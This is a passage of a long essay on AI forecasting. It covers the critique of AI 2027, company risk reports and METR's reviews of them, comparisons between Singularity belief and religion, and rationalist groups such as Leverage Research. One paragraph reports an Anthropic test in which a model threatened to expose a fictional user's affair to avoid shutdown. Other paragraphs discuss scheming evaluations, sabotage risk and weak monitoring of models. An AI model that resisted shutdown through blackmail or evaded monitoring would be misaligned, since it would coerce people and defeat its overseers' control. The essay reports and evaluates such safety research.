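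The forecast also had simpler problems. The supplement fitted a logistic curve to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulation did not use the result. It used dates the forecasters had entered themselves, and the most likely of these was about half a year earlier than the date from the fitted curve. A widely shared graph of the forecast showed a curve the model had not produced, and it put one AI system's time horizon at 30 minutes instead of 15.

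Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for factual errors before it was published. He agreed to drop the argument about release delays and to explain the benchmark step more clearly. He also ran new simulations, compared them with the graph and accepted that the graph did not represent the model. Titotal also had to correct an accusation that the forecasters had left a key parameter out of the write-up, when it was in a table.

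Lifland revised the model to treat the 10 percent as uncertain, and his estimates for the superhuman coder moved back by about two years, to a median of 2030 in the version he preferred. Titotal had written most of the critique before seeing this revision, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the criticism. Titotal thought the revision added parameters without new evidence. When the group published another model in December 2025, a reader asked for a second review, but titotal was "not super excited" to do one. Titotal was a volunteer who could stop at any time, and no editor was responsible for finding another reviewer.

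Few journal referees would have done this much work, or done it within about two months of publication. But the critique could not settle what would happen. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the same eleven measurements, and both matched almost equally well. One became infinite by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

The forecast has since proved more accurate than the model behind it. In August 2026 the blogger Zvi judged in *AI #181* that most of what *AI 2027* predicted for 2026 had happened. In November his *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* placed the speed-up in AI research several months ahead of the scenario. Zvi is sympathetic to the worries behind the forecast, and his verdict is a general impression. The steepest curve was still too fast, since the 80 percent horizon reached three hours only in April 2026, and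 in October staff at Anthropic still described AI mainly as an assistant in their research. *AI 2027* may have relied on good judgement that its equations did not capture. If so, readers were right to take the forecast seriously even though titotal was right about the model.

### When the evidence belongs to a company

Titotal could check *AI 2027* because its authors had published their code. AI companies now hold much of the best evidence about an intelligence explosion, and their reports on their own systems seldom go through journal peer review.

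The experiments in such reports can fall short of ordinary scientific standards. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that many tests of whether AI systems deceive people rely on anecdotes and lack hypotheses or control conditions. In one well-known test, an Anthropic model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Most news coverage did not explain that the researchers had repeatedly tried to produce this behaviour. The lead researcher defended the test as a deliberate demonstration of what could go wrong. That is a reasonable purpose, but a referee would have asked how often the behaviour occurs when nobody is trying to provoke it.

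Anthropic has begun to publish outside reviews of its risk assessments. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of the company's models taking actions that would contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. The company released the report with an internal review and an external one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR saw drafts with and without the redactions.

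The next review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was more critical. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 conclusion that the risk from its models automating research was very low. Because Anthropic planned to revise its report, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review, with an appendix on the differences, which together show more of the exchange between author and referee than journal readers usually see.

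The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), worked from the unredacted version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

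After reading some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, the reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, thought that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers could not have discovered this without the examples, even if they studied the 186-page public version as closely as Zvi did in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal report, so they could test Anthropic's reasoning but not the data behind it. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or block its publication, whereas a journal would not normally let an author veto a referee's report. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments.

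METR had much more direct access to the data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 members of staff. METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of benchmarks (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Computing power for training had not grown any faster, and METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the current speed-up.

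This is the best evidence so far that AI is accelerating AI research. Data from Anthropic's unreleased models makes it much harder to argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Zvi points out that someone could still argue this from the public models alone. METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they do not seem to have merely found what they were looking for.

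Outsiders can check only part of the case. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers considered most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material and describe some of it in general terms. It acknowledged that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The redactions cover METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress, and whether an explosion occurs depends largely on those bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times as it received more detail. A second group with the same access might reach a different conclusion.

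Anthropic's reason for secrecy is plausible, although secrecy falls far short of Merton's norm that findings belong to everyone. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out, and evidence that its research was speeding up could attract investors as well as worry regulators. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News, but AI companies give it free access to their models. It still partly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the company's models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

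### Who chooses the judges?

People who defend online criticism can point to *AI 2027*. Its critics had the code, its authors replied to them, and the whole exchange is still public. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem. They avoided some of academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths.

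In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors studied this ecosystem as an epistemic culture, meaning the practices by which a group produces knowledge and decides what counts as knowledge. They traced how effective altruism, the study of existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and examined four practices that keep them together: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these practices reinforce one another. For example, a newcomer may get career advice from the community, publish on its forums and compete for its prizes, so the same circle recruits the newcomer and then reads and rewards their work. The abstract of a talk on the research at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describes a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims".

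The study describes one community in detail and deliberately does not examine parallel communities in depth. It therefore cannot show that AI safety is more closed than, say, academic economics, where a small number of people also edit the journals, referee the papers and train the students. The way a community publishes also doesn't show whether its forecasts are wrong. But the study does identify a weakness in open criticism. The hundreds of people who commented on *AI 2027* may have included very few who doubted its basic assumptions, and a specialist in industrial productivity who never visits the forums is unlikely to have been asked.

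The community sometimes rewards people who disagree with it. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI, and one of the first prizes went to economists who used interest rates to argue that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. But the funder still chose the questions and the judges. A journal editor also chooses the reviewers, often from a narrow field, but can appoint someone the author has never heard of and require the author to answer the criticism. Forecasters could get much of that benefit without the delay of journal review by paying a few outside specialists to criticize a model before its release and publishing their reports, as Open Philanthropy did for its work on economic growth.

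That would work for a model whose code is public. When the evidence is inside a company, the company decides who can see it and what they may publish. Zvi has suggested that Congress subpoena METR's full report, which would let people Anthropic did not select see the evidence.

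## Is belief in the Singularity a form of religious faith?

Some critics object more to people's reasons for believing the forecasts than to how forecasters check their work. Their best-known taunt is "the rapture of the nerds". Many evangelical Christians expect the Rapture, an event in which Christ lifts living believers up to heaven. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod used a version of the phrase in a 1998 novel, and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used the phrase as the title of their 2012 novel.

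People who mock belief in the Singularity as religious usually mix three claims: that ideas about the Singularity resemble religious ideas, that they came from religious ideas, and that people hold them on faith. A resemblance may explain why the ideas are appealing, which is a reason to watch for wishful thinking, but it is not evidence that they are false. If the ideas came from religion, people might have absorbed them from their culture without any new evidence, so a critic could fairly ask what evidence there is. Only the claim about faith, if true, would show that believers are unreasonable, and even then they could be right.

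Cosmologists have had a similar dispute. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, an atheist, held the idea's resemblance to Genesis against it. Most physicists accepted a hot beginning after radio astronomers reported, in 1965, the faint radiation that it should have left behind.

### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

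Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation within the world, longing for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. His religious sources include the Book of Revelation, Paul's letters and two Jewish works, 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra. He found all three elements in popular books about robots and AI, chiefly those of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) adds a fourth, a world divided in two.

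| Element | Apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | Evil powers make good people suffer | Bodies make people learn slowly, forget and die |
| New world | God soon defeats evil and founds a pure kingdom | Machine intelligence spreads across the universe |
| New bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | People copy their minds into machines and live for ever |

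Moravec predicts a future in two stages, much like the one in Revelation, where Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys the old world and creates a New Jerusalem. In Moravec's version, robots first give people a comfortable life, which Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden, and biological life later gives way to minds in machines. Moravec and Kurzweil even expect the dead to return, as simulations accurate enough to be as good as the originals.

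Some of these matches are loose. Revelation describes moral evil, which a poor memory is not. Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil describes a Last Judgement that separates the righteous from the wicked. A story in which a bad present gives way to a good future also fits the campaign to eradicate polio. The resemblance is strongest in the new bodies and the return of the dead, which are much more specific.

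Both of those belong to the idea of uploading, and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on either. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) also mentions exceptions among the popular authors, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. "Apocalyptic AI" therefore describes a few influential books well but covers only one version of the Singularity hypothesis.

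### Uploading and resurrection

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot examined that version in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*. She calls it "techno-supernaturalism" and sees it as the kind of new religion that the biologist Julian Huxley wanted in the 1950s, centred on evolution and drawing on science. Maimonides, a twelfth-century rabbi, taught that souls without bodies would enjoy a bliss that nobody on Earth can comprehend, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly describes a posthuman joy that people today cannot fathom. Saint Anselm found the light in which God dwells too bright to look at directly, and Kurzweil recommends squinting at the Singularity out of the corner of one's eye. The physicist Frank Tipler himself identifies the "spiritual body" that Paul promised after death with a simulated body in a computer.

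Proudfoot's main argument is about whether an upload would be the same person as the original. Moravec and Kurzweil think it would, because they take a person to be a pattern of information, which can move from a brain to a computer. Suppose technicians record the pattern of Anna's brain and, after her death, start two copies, one on the Internet and one in a robot on a distant planet. If anyone with Anna's pattern is Anna, both copies are Anna, so they are the same person. But they are in different places and have different experiences. Moravec replies that both are Anna at first and become separate people as their memories diverge. The contradiction remains, because if each is still the person who was Anna, they are still one person.

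Upgrades are also a problem, because Anna's pattern changes whenever she gains a new ability. On a strict reading, the first upgrade kills her. Proudfoot considers letting identity come in degrees, as in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be 70 percent true. This avoids the contradictions, but it would be only partly true that Anna had survived, which is less than the futurists promised.

Proudfoot also argues that Kurzweil holds some of these beliefs on faith. Kurzweil admits that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, yet he still believes that a person is a pattern. Proudfoot compares this to Voltaire's description of faith as believing what appears to be false. Kurzweil also says that he would accept an upload as conscious if it seemed so, although no objective test can prove that it is. Proudfoot compares this to Luther's advice to believe without consulting reason. The first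 comparison is fair, but the second seems harsh, because people have no proof that their neighbours are conscious either.

The predicted resurrection of everyone who has ever lived requires still more trust. Moravec thinks future machines could work out the past from traces left in the solar system, but Proudfoot points out that the same traces would fit many different pasts. The machines would also have to want to revive people. Tipler expects them to feel an obligation to us like the one children feel to their parents, but Proudfoot answers that a superhuman mind may not share this human attitude.

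She explains the appeal of all this with terror management theory, a psychological theory that people want to live but know they will die, and control the resulting terror by believing in immortality and powerful protectors. Proudfoot suggests that the Singularity is a new therapy for the same anxiety, with AI and neuroscience in place of revelation. The evidence for this is mixed. Armstrong and Sotala did not find that people predict human-level AI just in time to save themselves. About twenty laboratories also failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic experiments in a joint project published in 2022, though the theory's supporters dispute the analysis. Proudfoot adds in a footnote that a psychological explanation would not make the Singularity hypothesis false.

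The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, whose reply follows her chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, accepts most of the parallels. He doubts that they need a psychological explanation, because he finds it obvious that the technological version came from the religious one. But he dismisses the puzzles about identity as "analytic nitpicking". He says that nearly every atom in his body and every belief in his mind has changed since childhood, and that he is the same person only because the changes were continuous. He thinks the real problem with resurrection by computer is that it breaks this continuity and leaves the revived mind without its body and surroundings. Replacing body parts one by one with electronics might avoid both problems.

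Heylighen's proposal improves on reviving the dead from a file, but it does not solve Anna's problem, because someone could copy her brain once it was fully electronic. Whether a copy of Anna would be Anna matters to anyone who hopes to live for ever, but machines could design better machines either way.

### Where the ideas came from

Geraci argues that belief in transcendent machines and uploading comes from the apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture. As evidence he compares the United States with Japan, where followers of Shinto find sacred power in natural and manufactured things as well as in gods. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. The Japanese welcomed robots into ordinary life and put less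 emphasis on escaping the body. This fits the view that religion shapes ideas about technology, but the two countries differ in many other ways, and Geraci accepts that the comparison needs considerably more data.

The evidence of religious influence is stronger for some individuals than for others. Heylighen notes that Tipler later made clear he was a devout Catholic who took doctrine rather literally. Moravec's known influences, according to Geraci in *Engineering Prophecies*, were Arthur C. Clarke and other science-fiction writers. Clarke's readers could have absorbed Christian themes indirectly, but this is much harder to show.

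Religion and futurism could also resemble each other because people look to both to fulfill the same wishes. Hughes (2012), who directs a transhumanist institute, writes that people imagined radically better lives as soon as they could think abstractly. People who dread death might invent heaven in one age and uploading in another, without either idea causing the other. A hope of immortality is therefore weak evidence that futurism descends from Christianity, though a detail as specific as Moravec's two-stage future is stronger evidence.

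Proving that Singularity forecasts descend from religious ideas would not settle whether they are true. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of its origin the genetic fallacy. Origins do matter when someone cites the number of believers as evidence. If a thousand engineers expect mind uploading because they all grew up with the same stories, their agreement adds little. But a culture's religious background does not make a measurement of how fast AI systems are improving any less reliable.

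In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci treats the parallels as a reason for doubt, because no apocalyptic vision has come true so far. He concedes that technological progress can be measured, which makes Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts more promising than a vision someone had in the night. He then objects that exponential growth cannot last, because resources are limited and unexpected things will happen. This is a better objection, and it does not depend on the comparison with religion.

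### The argument that believers are fideists

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, in their chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, ask whether anyone has enough evidence to believe in the Singularity. They borrow a nine-point scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, which runs from certainly false to certain. A claim in the middle is "counterbalanced", meaning that a rational person would not bet either way. Above that come probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident and certain. Their argument has five steps:

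1. The Singularity is weighty, unseen and temporally removed. People who expect it change their plans, nobody has seen a superintelligent machine, and none will arrive in the immediate future. The miracles of Christianity, such as the Resurrection, share these properties.
2. In science, belief in such an event needs either rationalist or empiricist support. Rationalist support is a logically valid argument whose premises are all at least probable. Empiricist support is direct perception of the event or the beings involved, perhaps with some deduction added.
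3. The main argument for the Singularity does not provide rationalist support, because its premises are not even probable.
4. Nor is there empiricist support, because nobody perceives anything that shows such machines are coming.
5. Believers in the Singularity are therefore fideists, who believe on faith.

The "main argument" in step 3 is Chalmers's argument that AI will lead to AI+ and then to AI++, without his proviso about defeaters. The three chapter authors doubt it for several reasons. First, it is logically consistent to suppose that human minds process information in ways that no ordinary computer can, in which case computers might never match people. Second, more than two thousand years after Aristotle began to formalise reasoning, no machine could write programs as well as a mediocre beginner, though they admit that this "isn't much of an argument". They also complain that believers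 never explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence, except in speed.

Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, answered the point about human minds by arguing that cognitive scientists generally treat the mind as a collection of algorithms, and that any algorithm can run on an ordinary computer. He suspects that people who deny this are clinging to human exceptionalism, like those who once denied that humans are animals. His answer works only if the mind is a collection of algorithms, which his opponents question. But they have shown only that human-level AI is not certain to be possible. That doesn't make it improbable, just as the logical possibility that the sun will not rise tomorrow doesn't make sunrise improbable.

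Vinge addressed the complaint about speed by asking readers to imagine a machine that passes the Turing test and then runs much faster, which he called "weak superhumanity". At a thousand times human speed, it could do a year's thinking in about nine hours. Bringsjord and his co-authors anticipate this reply with an example about aliens who play perfect chess because they have fast hardware. The aliens would not impress them, since people already know a method for perfect chess and lack only the time to carry it out. But nobody knows a method for curing dementia, and a thousand years of competent research on it in one year would matter a great deal. Vinge himself expected superhuman intelligence to involve much more than speed.

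Vinge also attacked step 2, which is probably the argument's weakest point. He wrote that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics. Scientists combine reasoning with observations designed to disprove as much as possible. When they cannot do that for a future technology, planners can compare several scenarios and watch for signs of each. Vinge thought it fine if some entrepreneurs had a little faith as well, because without it the world would lose or delay many innovations.

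The rationalist standard in step 2 is also too easy to meet. Suppose each of Chalmers's three premises has a 60 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it. All three are then "probable", but the chance that they are all true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. For that chance to pass 50 percent, the premises would have to average about 79 percent. A careful person might therefore accept every premise as probable and still think a Singularity unlikely. The same person could reasonably prepare for a 22 percent chance of it without relying on faith.

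### The programming milestone

To support steps 3 and 4, Bringsjord and his co-authors wrote that no computer in 2012 could take a standard mathematical specification of an arbitrary function on the natural numbers and produce a program that computes it, even when the function was as simple as those in introductory programming classes. Neither a computer nor a person could do this for every function, because mathematicians can specify some functions that no program can compute, such as one that indicates whether a given program will eventually stop. A fair test would cover only the exercises that teachers set for beginners.

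Machines passed that version years ago, and AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories. The chapter's other example, that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any computer in conversation, is also no longer true. Vinge had replied in 2012 that the programming task sounded feasible with the computers of the time. He also said that people tend to call a milestone trivial only after a machine has reached it. Sceptics could now call programming trivial, but the three authors would have to explain why they chose it as a sign of how far machines were from human intelligence.

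Now that AI has reached the milestone, their main evidence against Chalmers's first premise is gone. The premise is still unproven, because AI research depends on people. The evidence for his later premises is weaker. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI can speed up its own development, but not that the process will continue to AI++. Someone who now thinks an intelligence explosion fairly likely can cite measurements, and so is not a fideist. Someone who was certain of it in 2012 may have been one, because later evidence does not justify an earlier belief.

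### What counts as a religion?

The anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion in 1871 as belief in spiritual beings. Kurzweil's forecasts do not meet this definition, because he expects everything in them to happen through physics and engineering. Geraci himself says that almost all the authors he studies reject the God of Judaism and Christianity. In a 2016 survey of users of LessWrong, the web forum where much of the discussion of AI risk began, 84 percent of those who answered the question held no religious views.

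Other scholars define religion by what it does for people. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. By this standard, transhumanist groups are religious because they offer a sense of transcendence, a purpose and a community. Geraci also applies Chidester's term "authentic fake" to these groups. The term describes practices that are fraudulent but still serve real religious functions.

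A functional definition helps sociologists compare movements, but it is very broad. Chidester has applied his approach to baseball and Coca-Cola. The definition also doesn't address whether a belief is supported by evidence. Concern about climate change gives some activists a purpose and a community, but that doesn't alter the fact that the climate is warming. A critic who shows that belief in the Singularity serves religious functions, and then dismisses it as if it were belief in miracles, has switched from a functional definition of religion to one based on the supernatural.

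A few groups accept the religious label. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded Way of the Future, a church for worshipping a godhead based on AI. He dissolved it in 2020 and announced its return in 2023. Terasem, which the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt and her wife Bina founded in 2004, teaches that death is optional and God is technological. It encourages people to store digital records of themselves in the hope that future software will revive them. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, builds on the Latter-day Saint belief that people can become like God, and its members see technology as one of the means. Most of them believe in a God who already exists, whereas engineers would still have to build Levandowski's.

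Larger transhumanist groups, such as Humanity+, generally call themselves philosophical or scientific, according to Geraci. That is weak evidence that they aren't religious. He cites the scholar Ian Reader, whose Japanese acquaintances assured him that Japanese religion no longer existed while they went on absorbing its ideas and practices. Religious vocabulary is also weak evidence that a belief is religious. National Catholic Reporter describes Silicon Valley's language about AI as increasingly religious, and Kurzweil has called his own work a spiritual quest, but physicists also talk about a "God particle". It is more useful to ask what would change a person's mind. Economists who tried to measure whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration published a number that would count against that idea, but no comparable number could refute the teaching that death is optional.

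In his Scientific American column *Singularity Schtick*, the science journalist John Horgan called the Singularity movement a cult and a "rapture of the geeks", and described the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he had debated Kurzweil, as a revival meeting. He also made two better points. He argued that the intelligence of Kurzweil's admirers is no evidence for the Singularity, because Horgan also knows intelligent Catholics and Buddhists, and that doesn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. Against Kurzweil's argument that the small size of the genome limits the brain's complexity, he replied that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper levels of complexity, and that ten years of work on the human genome had produced few treatments. He was right about the biology, but this objection, like Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, is now much weaker against machines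 that do not copy the brain.

### Does belief in catastrophe fit the pattern?

Many people who now expect superhuman AI fear that it will kill everyone. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) argues that this fear also follows a religious pattern, with six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, an intervention from above, and utopia. In the AI version, mass unemployment is the suffering, a machine with the wrong goals is the threat, and the researcher who gives it the right goals takes the place of God. Thelot concludes from these similarities that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

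The match with religion depends on combining the beliefs of different people. In Thelot's version, the prophecy that technology will free humans from their bodies comes from optimists such as Kurzweil, while the threat comes from pessimists such as Yudkowsky. Thelot also describes the cataclysm as inevitable and necessary for paradise, but people who campaign to halt the development of superintelligence think the cataclysm is neither. They are closer to Jonah, who warned Nineveh that it would fall in forty days. God spared the city because its people changed their ways.

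Geraci's four elements fit the pessimists poorly too. Someone who thinks that AI will kill everyone need not despise the body or hope for a new one, and expects no chosen group to survive. Such a belief is especially hard to explain with terror management theory, because it makes death seem nearer and offers no afterlife. It may still satisfy other needs, such as the need to feel important. The writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, suspects that it also helps the industry, because predictions of doom, like predictions of salvation, make superintelligence sound all-powerful. He could be right about the effect on investors whatever the actual danger is.

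Even a close match with the six stages would not make a warning safe to ignore. In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, scientists in a quarrelling world release the energy of the atom. Atomic bombs destroy the great cities, and the survivors set up a world government and live in peace. The plot contains nearly all of Thelot's stages. Real atomic bombs were nonetheless used thirty-one years later, although no world government followed.

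Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which people expected the apocalypse. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who announces a date without evidence, but it is poor evidence about human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction.

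## Do the communities around the Singularity behave like research groups or like sects?

Whether a doctrine sounds religious doesn't determine how carefully people check it or how they treat doubters. Even scientists can treat anyone who doubts an ordinary theory as a traitor. Sociologists of religion therefore classify groups partly by who holds authority and what belonging requires of members, whatever the members believe.

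### Who may decide what is true?

The German sociologist Max Weber, whose *Economy and Society* appeared after his death in 1920, gave three reasons why people accept someone's authority: tradition, legal rules and charisma. Charismatic authority rests on followers' belief that a leader has exceptional gifts. It lasts only as long as that belief, so a prophet or general who keeps failing will lose it. It also has trouble outlasting its first generation, because followers want steady incomes and leaders die. Weber described how followers then make charisma routine by turning the leader's mission into paid posts and written rules, and by agreeing on a way to choose a successor.

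Roy Wallis, a British sociologist who studied Scientology in the 1970s, distinguished cults from sects by who may decide what is true. In what he called a cult, every member may. People borrow an idea, mix it with others and drop it again, and nobody can be a heretic because nobody has the power to define heresy. In a sect, some authority has that power and claims privileged access to the truth. Dianetics, for example, began in 1950 as a self-help therapy that amateurs changed as they liked. Its inventor, L. Ron Hubbard, then developed Scientology, in which he controlled the doctrine. Wallis's sect is therefore the more controlling kind of group, which newspapers usually call a cult.

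Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge, in *The Future of Religion* (1985), sorted new religions by how much they organise their followers. Followers of an "audience cult" read books or attend lectures and never join anything. Followers of a "client cult" pay for a service, such as astrological advice. A "cult movement" has members and tries to meet all their religious needs. Leaving a movement is harder than giving up a book, because a member who leaves may lose most of their friends.

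An outsider can turn these ideas into four questions about any group:

1. Can members contradict the leader in public and remain members?
2. Can they leave without losing their job, home or friends?
3. Do they use evidence from outsiders, including critics?
4. When the group makes a mistake, does someone correct it where everyone can see?

The last two cover some of the same ground as Thagard's criterion for pseudoscience.

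### Extropians, readers and customers

The Extropians were probably the first organised community to discuss the Singularity at length. Max More and Tom Bell launched their magazine, *Extropy*, in California in 1988, and an email list followed in 1991. More wrote the movement's statement of principles, but members argued constantly with him and with one another. In 1998 Hanson collected criticisms of Vinge's Singularity for the magazine, and More was among the sceptics because he expected economic and social obstacles to slow the change. His institute closed in 2006, declaring its work essentially done. Most of this evidence comes from the Extropians' own magazine and emails, which show much more about how they argued in public than about how they behaved in private.

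Many Extropians admired the engineer Eric Drexler, who wrote a popular book on nanotechnology, the manufacture of things atom by atom. In *The Visioneers* (2013), the historian Patrick McCray used archives and interviews to study Drexler and the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who designed space colonies. McCray describes them as combining speculation about the future with detailed technical design, then recruiting public supporters and patrons for their ideas. This suggests that someone can be both a researcher and a campaigner without being a prophet. However, Drexler and O'Neill had technical training and published their calculations, so the description may not fit their fans.

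Kurzweil's following has consisted mostly of readers. The religion scholar Amarnath Amarasingam, in *Transcending Technology* (2008), argued that futurology is a new religious movement with charismatic leaders, authoritative texts and notions of salvation. Religion Dispatches' *The Cult of Kurzweil* similarly treats Kurzweil's and Moravec's books as the core of a belief system, and says that believers follow health regimes to stay alive until they can upload their minds. But a study of books cannot show how many readers accept the whole system, or whether those who don't meet with disapproval.

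Singularity University, which Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded in 2008, sold courses to people who then returned to their ordinary jobs. It gave no degrees, and its first nine-week summer programme cost $25,000. Stark and Bainbridge would probably have placed Kurzweil's following somewhere between an audience cult and a client cult, if they had accepted it as religious. Kurzweil's readers and customers can contradict him and leave whenever they like. Yet he has graded his own forecasts far more generously than anyone else has, so his following may still be bad at correcting him.

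For *On Not Dying* (2020), the anthropologist Abou Farman did fieldwork among Americans who hope that technology will let them live indefinitely, including people who have arranged to be frozen after death. He saw their projects as a product of secular culture, which rejects the soul and the afterlife but does not remove the wish for them. His disagreement with Amarasingam is partly about what "religious" means. Fieldwork is the better method for learning how members treat one another, but Farman studied people who want to live forever, and many people who forecast AI do not share that hope.

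### The Singularity Institute and LessWrong

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, initially to build a superhuman AI. In 2009 he launched the forum LessWrong around the Sequences, his long series of essays on thinking more rationally. The people who gathered around these essays call themselves rationalists.

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, by Brennan, a rationalist, is the most detailed account of how such groups go wrong. Brennan argues that the Sequences contain an implicit promise that readers can learn an art of thinking, solve all their problems and join a small elite who will shape humanity's future. Several of Brennan's interviewees thought this promise provided the raw material for a cult. Brennan adds that Yudkowsky shows little interest in leading one. He keeps his distance from community-building, discourages social isolation and surrounds himself with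 people who disagree with him. He could still be a charismatic leader by Weber's definition, because charisma depends on what followers believe about a leader, whether or not the leader seeks it.

LessWrong's archive contains good evidence for both answers. In 2010 a user posted an argument that a future AI might punish people who had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post as dangerous to readers, and the site banned discussion of it for years. Letting one person decide which ideas the others may discuss is how a sect behaves. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted a long argument on LessWrong that people should not donate to the Singularity Institute and that its plans might make AI more dangerous. Members voted it among the most popular posts in the site's history. Muehlhauser, the institute's director at the time, accepted many of the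 criticisms of how it was run, and a funder that Karnofsky led later gave it several million dollars.

By then Yudkowsky no longer managed the institute, which had salaried staff and in 2013 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This is close to what Weber called the routinization of charisma. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research secret, so outsiders could not check it. Two years later it announced that this line of research had largely failed. Few research groups announce such failures publicly, but readers had to trust MIRI's account of what had failed and why.

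### Leverage Research

Leverage Research, an independent organisation that Geoff Anders founded in 2011, did worse on all four questions. Its staff tried to develop a complete theory of psychology, called Connection Theory, and practised it on one another in "debugging" sessions that could last six hours. Some came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They first called these processes "demons" as a metaphor, but according to Brennan many later took the occult seriously. Towards the end, rival factions were fighting each other with rituals.

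Researchers at Leverage lived together and mostly dated within the group. Leverage provided their meals, transport and therapy, and handled their mail. Some found after leaving that they could no longer cope alone. Each research group kept its work secret from the others, so nobody in the saner groups could warn the rest. Interviewees said there was no single wrongdoer, and that the same people were often both victims and perpetrators. Leverage therefore doesn't fit the usual picture of a sect, in which one leader controls everyone. Brennan found that picture more accurate for Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. When a member objected to the leader's behaviour, the leader would consult several other members and send whoever agreed with him to talk to the objector.

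Brennan interviewed ten people who had been involved with such groups, including former partners and friends, and spoke to people who knew the early community. An outsider might not have got such frank answers. However, ten interviews cannot show how common these groups are. Brennan knows of perhaps half a dozen in a community of thousands. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are just "more interestingly dysfunctional" than other people.

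At Leverage, staff who worked on something outside the group, such as a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, while those who spent their days on one another's psychology did not. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, also worked on psychology, but it mostly tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that did not seem to help. The people in the healthier groups may have been different to begin with, but the pattern suggests that regular contact with evidence that can prove members wrong protects a group better than a shared interest in rationality does.

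### The Zizians

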